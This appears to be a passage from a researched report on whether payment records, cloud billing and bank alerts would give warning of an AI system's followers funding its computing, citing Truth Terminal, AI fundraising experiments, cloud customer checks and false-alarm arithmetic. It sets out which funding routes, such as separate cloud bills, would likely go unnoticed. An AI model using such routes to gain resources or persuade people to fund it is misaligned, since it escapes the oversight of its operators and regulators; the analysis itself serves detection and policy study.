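After GOAT took off, Ayrey said he managed the bot's wallet. He promised to transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity and not to change its token holdings until there was a transparent process for deciding on changes. He also owned 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him, and said he had not traded since the excitement began because he knew too much about how the bot worked. The ledger may show that the two wallets are separate, but only his word and any legal documents establish that one of them belongs to the bot.

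In early 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation to hold Truth Terminal's intellectual property and the assets in its wallet. CryptoRank reports that a review had found Ayrey legally responsible for the wallet, and that the foundation could hire staff and buy GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. His aim for 2025 was to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity", but that phrase doesn't describe its legal status, and the foundation would own any GPUs it bought.

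Around the same time, the project sold some of its Fartcoin, another memecoin, in a private deal instead of on an exchange, ChainCatcher reported. Ayrey said the sale was conditional on the tokens being "held responsibly", according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. A private sale avoids flooding the market but leaves no exchange record of the trade. The ledger would still show the tokens moving, but the price and conditions would be in the contract, and the payment might go to a bank account.

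There is no good public evidence that the bot has gained independent control of its money since then. Index.vn reports that Ayrey compared the arrangement to a child star's trust fund. Unlike the beneficiary of a trust, the bot could not take him to court. Ayrey discussed spending proposals with the bot, whose requests included a million dollars for a film, and said he would consider them within reason.

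### Other claims of AI systems with money

In *When AI Agents Become Crypto Millionaires*, Niklas Schmidt, an Austrian lawyer who specialises in cryptocurrency, calls Truth Terminal crypto's first AI millionaire. Similar later claims need at least as much scrutiny. In June 2026, the motivational speaker Tony Robbins said that his AI agent, Bartok, had bought a Sony robot dog with its own earnings. He said Bartok had made 12 digital collectibles and sold them to other agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents.

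Robbins offered no evidence, and Blaze News' *Tony Robbins says his AI agent bought a robot* (2026) points out that humans also had access to Moltbook. Even if he was right, the agent had sold something rather than collected donations. The purchase would also have been easy to trace to a person, because the robot dog went to his house.

Attachment to a model does not necessarily lead to pooled money either. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, including some who were deeply attached to the model. The company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Each subscriber paid OpenAI separately for a service, so they were not pooling resources.

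There seems to be no clear public example of a dangerous following paying for an AI system. Truth Terminal is not one, since published accounts of its money describe an artist, a billionaire and a crowd of traders, and mention no threat to anyone. The lack of public examples is only weak evidence that no such following exists, because a collection of 20,000 dollars would rarely make the news.

### Whether an AI system can raise money by talking to people

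The best evidence on AI fundraising comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026. The last of its four experiments compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising company. Between 2016 and 2023, AppcoUK had raised more than 820,000 pounds for Save the Children, the charity used in the experiment.

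Each participant had a text conversation with the AI system, a canvasser or, in the control group, an AI system that discussed a neutral topic. The experimenters had told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, and they did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A typical conversation lasted ten minutes. Participants then chose how much of a one-pound bonus to give to Save the Children.

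Claude increased donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, while the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude persuaded slightly more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. The headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less precise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

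The sums were tiny, and across five hundred people Claude's advantage over the canvassers would come to about 74 pounds. Nobody knows whether that advantage would hold if people were asked for 40 dollars of their own money. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, so they had a reason to keep talking. The canvassers had to type to strangers, without using their voices or faces. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect from either the AI system or the canvassers.

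The experiment also differs from the case under examination because a human team told Claude to raise money for a famous children's charity, which received the donations. The results do not show that an AI system would ask for money unprompted or that people would give as generously to pay for its servers. An AI system's followers might give more readily than strangers, or they might know that they were talking to a machine and be more careful.

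An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence on the first possibility. In it, AI systems asked people to support real British petitions and the organisations behind them. In the first of two experiments, with 8,000 participants, the conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign and raised the average donation by 8 pence. In exploratory analyses, the effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the effects on opinions among those who did not.

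If that pattern holds elsewhere, an AI system might be better at getting money from existing followers than from strangers. It would not need to make them more devoted, because the study found no correlation between changes in people's opinions and changes in their behavior. A researcher who surveyed followers' beliefs could therefore miss a sharp rise in giving.

Both studies examined brief conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to AI persuasion may be getting people to engage at all. Followers who talk to a system every day already engage with it. But neither study tested repeated requests, which might build a habit of giving or annoy people.

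If an AI system asked its followers for money, their banks would see ordinary transfers. The request would be in the chat records, which belong to whoever runs the system. That might be the custodian or a large AI company with its own safety staff.

### What computing providers know about their customers

A cloud provider rents out computing power over the internet. It normally has a customer's account name, email address, payment details, the internet addresses the customer connects from, and a precise record of which machines they rented and for how long. It can see that a customer who used to spend 40 dollars a month now rents dozens of powerful chips. It usually knows much less about what the chips are doing, because customers expect privacy and many encrypt their data.

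A hardware seller can no longer observe a machine after delivery, and no provider learns anything about a home computer that a follower lends.

American banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious activity, but cloud providers have no equivalent general duty. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls technology exports, proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to set up customer identification programmes. The bureau compared these programmes to "Know Your Customer" rules in other industries, and listed fraud and the facilitation of terrorism among the risks that the checks would address.

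The proposal was narrower than the banking rules because it aimed to identify foreign customers and report them to the Commerce Department (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) describes it as a duty to verify foreign persons' identities. A provider would have to establish that American customers were not foreign, but an American organiser could then rent machines without further checks under this rule.

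Providers would also have to file a report when they knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Being aware of a high probability of such a transaction would count as knowing. Training creates or changes a model, but followers who wanted to keep an existing one going would mostly need to run it, so their server would probably not trigger a report even if they all lived abroad.

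The definition of the services covered was much broader. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it would have included proxy services and the systems that translate domain names into internet addresses. The rule could have reached companies that don't rent out AI chips.

The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, listed it as unfinished based on a March 2025 copy. In 2026, *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, from VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, still referred to the final rule in the future tense and said that providers would have a year to comply once it came out. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

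VOVE ID adds that by January 2026 the government had built customer checks into its export licences for advanced AI chips. If so, the checks apply to large shipments abroad and would not affect an American who bought a few graphics cards from a shop.

Cloud providers can still check customers voluntarily, and they have a commercial reason to, since some people rent machines with stolen cards. Providers also have to comply with sanctions. But fraud teams look for customers who won't pay, so five hundred followers paying on time with their own cards would look like good customers.

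### Who decided to buy the server

Suppose the organiser of the server campaign places his order. His bank records a transfer of 20,000 dollars to a supplier, and the supplier has an invoice in his name. This payment could have at least three histories.

| Who decided | What happened | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | It named the server in a conversation, and the organiser ordered exactly that | The full chat records and the instructions that the organiser had given the model |
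| The organiser | He had already chosen the server and kept prompting the model until it asked for one | Discarded drafts, earlier prompts and his own searches for prices |
| The followers | They voted in a group chat, and he carried out the result | The vote and the messages around it |

Real cases would be less clear-cut. The organiser might offer the AI system a choice of three servers, or the followers might vote for whatever they thought it wanted, but the transfer and the invoice would be the same in every case.

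Paying in cryptocurrency would not settle the question either, because a valid signature shows only that someone or something used the private key. The organiser may have clicked a button, or the program may have acted on its own or under a rule he had written earlier. Investigators would need the program's logs and settings, and would need to find out who else had a copy of the key.

Payment records also omit requests that the custodian refused. Truth Terminal's posts asked about a yacht before Ayrey explained that 50,000 dollars would not buy one, and no ledger records that request. If an AI system made a hundred requests and its custodian approved the ten most sensible, the accounts would show only ten sensible purchases. Investigators would have to read the conversations to find out what the other ninety requests were for.

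## Whether the signals would appear in time

An investigator might learn from a custodian's chat records what an AI system had asked for and what its followers intended to do. But someone would need a reason to request those records before the followers acted. An invented case can illustrate when that reason might appear.

Suppose that 5,000 followers of an AI system each give 40 dollars a month, and that the organisers spend the full 200,000 dollars on rented computing power. That monthly sum is ten times what the server campaign raised in total. The followers and the detection rates in the calculations are invented, but the computing prices are real.

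### What 200,000 dollars a month would buy

Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand price for an Nvidia H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Customers who commit for longer usually pay less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026.

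| Chip and terms | Price per hour | Chip-hours for $200,000 | Chips running all month |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, on demand | $4.50 | 44,400 | 61 |
| B200, a newer chip, on demand | $8.50 | 23,500 | 32 |
| H100, one-year contract | $2.35 | 85,100 | 117 |

Sixty-one H100s are far too few to train a leading AI model, but they could run several copies of an existing one around the clock. The group would be a minor customer. Its 600,000 dollars would have been about 0.1% of the 574.9 million dollars that Nebius's cloud business took in during the second quarter of 2026.

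An analyst who knew only the group's spending could misjudge its computing power by a factor of nearly two, depending on the contract. Nebius's price rise alone would have reduced the number of chips the group could afford from 71 to 61, even if no follower gave less.

### What each route would show

If the gifts went into a company account, the payment processor would probably combine them. With weekly payouts, the bank would see about four deposits a month of $50,000 each and a payment to a cloud provider, much as it would for a small software firm. The bank would know who owned the company, but the government probably would not, now that US companies no longer have to report their owners to FinCEN. According to GAO (2026), agencies' searches of the ownership data had already fallen sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026.

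A campaign page would show everyone the appeal and the running total, and the platform might notice it as quickly as it noticed the truckers' convoy.

A public wallet for the AI system's following would show as many as 5,000 deposits a month, and whether that looked unusual would depend on the comparison. *Characterizing Bitcoin donations to open source software on GitHub* (2019) examined roughly 2,000 addresses that software projects had posted on the code-sharing site. Those addresses had received an average of 22 deposits each by January 2019, a total the following's wallet would pass within hours. But the following would look modest beside the more than 10,000 supporters of WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange who pooled $53 million in cryptocurrency in a single week in 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported.

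If the followers paid for computing separately, there would be no pool of money to notice. Each follower's 40 dollars would buy just under nine hours on an H100. A provider might notice many small customers running the same program at once, but it would learn this from its machines rather than its billing records.

### Recorded, unusual or understood

A bank may record a payment without finding it unusual, and an analyst who does find it unusual may still not learn what it is for. The four routes differ most in how easily someone could discover the payment's purpose.

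| Route | Who records the flow | Who might find it unusual | Where someone could learn the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company account | The bank, the processor and the cloud provider | The bank, if the company had described a different business | The company's appeals to followers, or its directors' answers |
| Campaign page | The platform, the processor and the organiser's bank | Platform staff, journalists and other readers | The appeal and the organiser's updates, if they are honest |
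| Public wallet | The blockchain | Anyone watching the address | The post that published the address |
| Separate bills | 5,000 followers' banks and one or more cloud providers | Probably nobody | Messages telling followers what to run |

Few bank alerts appear to reach an investigator. In a survey by the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* project, 19 large American banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of those reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. These figures imply that roughly one alert in 600 led to an inquiry.

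The survey is old, and the institute represents banks that would like lighter duties. An agency can also use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. But a paper from Swift, the network that carries payment instructions between banks, describes a similar pattern. It says banks turn 2 to 10% of alerts into reports and less than 10% of reports are of immediate use to law enforcement, though it cautions that such data is hard to collect.

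Many reports describe unusual activity that nobody has understood. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, describes "defensive" filings, which a bank makes because it could not fully verify that a transaction was legitimate. Such a report protects the bank from its regulator but is unlikely to help the police. A lawyer at Adams & Reese recalls that many reports concerned unusual but lawful conduct, without enough context to connect it to a suspected crime. A defensive report on the invented following might accurately describe a company that receives many small payments and buys computing power, but it would give an agent little reason to act.

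A report may go unread after a firm files it. Law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4% of the cash transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023, according to GAO findings cited in Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Cash reports require no suspicion, so agencies probably read a larger share of suspicious activity reports.

Critics sometimes make the system look even less productive than it is. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that about 275 criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service began with a report from a bank or other firm in fiscal 2025. He estimated the total number of investigations from earlier years. His comparison with 28.7 million reports is unfair because most of those were routine cash reports and he counts only one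 agency's investigations. Comparing the investigations with the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports is fairer, but still gives only about one new tax investigation for every 17,000 reports.

### How much warning would remain

Lead time is the time left between an authority's understanding of a signal and the first physical action:

lead time = day of action − day the flow becomes visible − reporting and review time

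Suppose the invented following's payments become visible to its bank on day 0. The bank reports them on day 30, the normal legal deadline, and an agency takes another 60 days to find the report and work out what it means. The agency therefore understands the payments on day 90, which is 15 days too late if a follower attacks someone on day 75. If the attack comes on day 540, the agency has a lead time of 450 days.

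The 60-day review is probably an optimistic assumption, since a report may sit in the database until somebody searches for the right name. Other assumptions change the result considerably.

| What happens | Lead time if action comes on day 75 | Lead time if action comes on day 540 |
|---|---|---|
| The bank reports in 30 days, and review takes 60 | −15 days | 450 days |
| The bank takes 60 days because it has no suspect | −45 days | 420 days |
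| The payments become visible only on day 90, followed by 30 days for reporting and 60 for review | −105 days | 360 days |
| A platform alerts the police in 5 days, and they take 10 to review the campaign | 60 days | 525 days |
| Nobody reads the report | None | None |

A longer plan would give the followers more money and the authorities more warning. By day 75, three monthly collections would have raised 600,000 dollars. By day 540, the total would be about 3.6 million dollars, enough to rent 800,000 chip-hours on demand. However, an attack that costs almost nothing could come on any day, so the size of the fund is a poor guide to when such an attack would happen.

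Authorities can act much faster on financial cases when they know what they are dealing with. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program helps victims of online fraud recover stolen transfers. In fiscal 2025, the program received reports of more than $362.6 million in losses, and its partners froze half of the money. Those cases start with a victim, a crime and an account to examine. An agency would have none of these if a movement's followers lawfully bought computing power, and even 450 days of warning would not give it legal grounds to stop the payments.

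### How many alerts would be right

Early warnings also have to be accurate enough to act on. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 groups that pool money online, and 10 of them are dangerous. The base rate, or the share of screened groups that are dangerous, is then 0.1%.

A financial signal detects 80% of the dangerous groups and gives a false alarm for 2% of the harmless ones. The agency would get 8 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so only about 4% of its alerts would be right. The general formula is:

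share of alerts that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of dangerous groups that the signal detects, and *f* is the share of harmless groups that set it off.

The agency could then check the 208 flagged groups for a second signal. Suppose this signal is independent of the first, detects 70% of dangerous groups and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. On average, 5.6 dangerous groups and 10 harmless ones would remain, so about 36% of the alerts would be right. But the agency would now miss more than four of the ten dangerous groups instead of two.

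All of these rates are guesses, so it is worth seeing what happens when they change.

| Change from the example | Alerts that are right with the original signal | Alerts that are right with both signals |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4% | 36% |
| 1 dangerous group instead of 10 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 100 dangerous groups instead of 10 | 29% | 85% |
| The original signal detects 50% of dangerous groups | 2% | 26% |
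| The original signal detects all dangerous groups | 5% | 41% |
| Its false-alarm rate is 0.5% | 14% | 69% |
| Its false-alarm rate is 10% | 0.8% | 10% |

Detecting every dangerous group would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, because so many harmless groups would still trigger false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would more than triple that share. An agency would therefore gain more from learning what ordinary followings look like than from adding to its list of suspicious patterns.

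The calculation for two signals depends heavily on whether they are independent. Suppose an agency looks for groups that receive many small gifts quickly, and then checks those groups for a large payment to one supplier. Almost any group that raises money to buy something will match both patterns. If 40% of the harmless groups with many small gifts also make such a payment, 80 of them will remain on the list and only about 6.5% of the alerts will be right.

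If all of the flagged harmless groups make a large payment, the extra check removes only dangerous groups from the list. Their share then falls below 3%, and the list becomes less accurate. A complaint from a follower's relative would probably be more useful because it comes from outside the accounts, but it might not be fully independent, since families often complain about the money.

### The older argument about false alarms

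Researchers had much the same argument about terrorism after the September 11 attacks. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) questioned the value of searching databases for patterns that might predict an attack. They noted that the US government had information about key members of the September 11 plot before the attacks.

In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares detecting terrorist plots with detecting credit card fraud. A card company that wrongly suspects fraud only has to phone the customer. Terrorist plots are very rare and have no well-defined profile, so he argues that even a very accurate system would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

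Kim Taipale (2007) told a Senate committee that the choice between security and privacy was false, and that many critics of data mining had misunderstood it. According to Vice, he called Jonas and Harper's arguments "pseudo-technical". Vice also reports that other experts expect enough data and better-tuned algorithms to reduce false alarms significantly, but notes that an FBI official joked in 2006 that leads from the National Security Agency's wiretaps meant more "calls to Pizza Hut".

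The example with two signals gives Taipale's side some support, since an independent check greatly improves a weak signal. But an agency needs known cases to tune a system, and no dangerous AI following is publicly known. If it used violent religious groups instead, it would be assuming that AI followings behave like them.

Schneier's conclusion also depends on what happens after an alert. A 4% success rate may be good enough if an analyst only reads the groups' public web pages. The analyst could read the pages of all 208 groups in a few weeks, with little harm to anyone, and might find a threat that justified a closer look. The same rate is much too low for freezing the groups' money or closing their accounts, because that would punish about 200 harmless groups.

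### Lawful collections that look alike

In November 2021, a group called ConstitutionDAO raised tens of millions of dollars to bid for a first printing of the US Constitution. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that manages some of its affairs through programs on a blockchain, often with votes by its token holders. The median donation was $206.26, according to Michigan Public's *A crowd-funded group lost an auction for a first edition* (2021). ConstitutionDAO lost the auction to a bid of $43.2 million.

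ConstitutionDAO would have seemed far more alarming than the invented following if judged by volume alone. Blockworks' *ConstitutionDAO Will Shut Down After Raising $49M* reports that 17,437 people gave about 48.9 million dollars, which the AI system's followers would need 20 years to match. ConstitutionDAO collected its money, lost the auction and announced its closure within a month, so a bank that took its full 30 days to report the collection would have done so after it was over.

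Outsiders could learn much more from what the organisers had published. Thirteen people held keys to the group's wallet, and nine had to sign before any money could move. Fortune (2021) reported before the auction that the group had promised refunds if it lost and told people not to give money they could not afford to lose. The group had also acknowledged a remote possibility that the keyholders would steal the funds.

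Some members wanted to keep the project going, perhaps by funding a political organisation, but the organisers decided to return the money. They then announced a refund method that caused the group's token to lose more than 82% of its value against the cryptocurrency ether within minutes, and had to abandon it. A few days after the auction, the wallet held only 2.3 million dollars. The organisers were returning money through Juicebox, the fundraising platform that had collected it, but someone who did not know this might suspect theft.

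A new church could produce the same totals as the AI system's following with far fewer people. If 400 families each gave 500 dollars a month, the church would receive 200,000 dollars a month and might pay most of it to a builder. It might also have a charismatic leader and members who gave more than their relatives thought wise. It might publish no accounts, since American churches do not have to file the annual financial return required of most charities.

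An open-source AI project would be even harder to distinguish from the invented following. If 5,000 programmers each paid 40 dollars a month for chips to develop a model that anyone can download, the project's bank account could match the following's to the dollar, including the payments to the cloud provider. The project would publish its code and model, though, so outsiders could check whether the computing had produced anything.

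Bitcoin donations to open source software projects resemble extremist fundraising on the blockchain. About 78% of the transactions in *Characterizing Bitcoin donations to open source software on GitHub* were incoming, compared with 79% for the far-right addresses that Jofre and colleagues traced. Measured in bitcoin, the software projects' average withdrawal was more than three times their average deposit, and they had passed on about 98% of what they received. Some of those deposits may not have been donations. Even so, a pattern of many small payments in and fewer, larger payments out would be a poor way to tell a neo-Nazi website from a software project.

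### Which features might separate them

A follower who gives up his savings has made a much larger commitment than one who gives 40 dollars a month. Aum demanded everything its full-time members owned, while ConstitutionDAO warned its donors against giving too much. If 20 members of the invented following gave 50,000 dollars each, they would add a million dollars, as much as all 5,000 followers normally give in five months. The organisers' bank could see the large gifts, but only the donors' banks would know that the donors had emptied their accounts.

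Suppose that 70% of dangerous groups take their members' savings. Monasteries and some other lawful groups do too, so suppose the same is true of 30% of the harmless groups that the original signal flagged. Adding this feature would raise the share of correct alerts from 4% to only about 9%. Taking savings is probably better evidence that a group is harming its members than that it will attack anyone else.

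Concentrated control is an even less useful signal because it is so common. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, examined 21 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) and found that a small share of participants held much of the voting power. An agency that treated concentrated control as suspicious would therefore flag many lawful groups among DAOs, which managed an estimated 12 billion dollars in early 2023.

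Concealed control is a stronger warning sign. A custodian who tells followers that an AI system decides how to spend their money, but secretly makes every decision himself, is deceiving them about something important. But investigators would need his messages as well as the bank's records to prove it, and some people conceal their ownership of a company just for privacy. The custodian also may not know how much he influences the system, as Truth Terminal's creator admitted about his own bot.

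Financial records are most useful for finding spending that contradicts the group's stated purpose. If the invented following promised to spend everything on computing but its cloud bills came to 50,000 dollars a month, its organisers would have to explain the other 150,000. A smaller bill could also mean that they had negotiated a lower price and were saving the difference, since the same 61 chips would cost about 200,000 dollars a month on demand but about 105,000 on a one-year contract.

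AssangeDAO, a group of Assange supporters, raised money for his legal fight against extradition and spent about 95% of it on a digital clock that counted his days in confinement. The group explained in its mission statement that the clock's sale was meant to raise money for his defence. A bank analyst who saw the payment without this explanation might have thought it a blatant misuse of donations.

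Spending that contradicts the stated purpose of a collection could also be evidence of fraud, so looking for it would probably identify more swindlers than violent followers. A following that openly collected money for computing and spent every dollar on it would pass this test, even if a few members were planning an attack with their own money.
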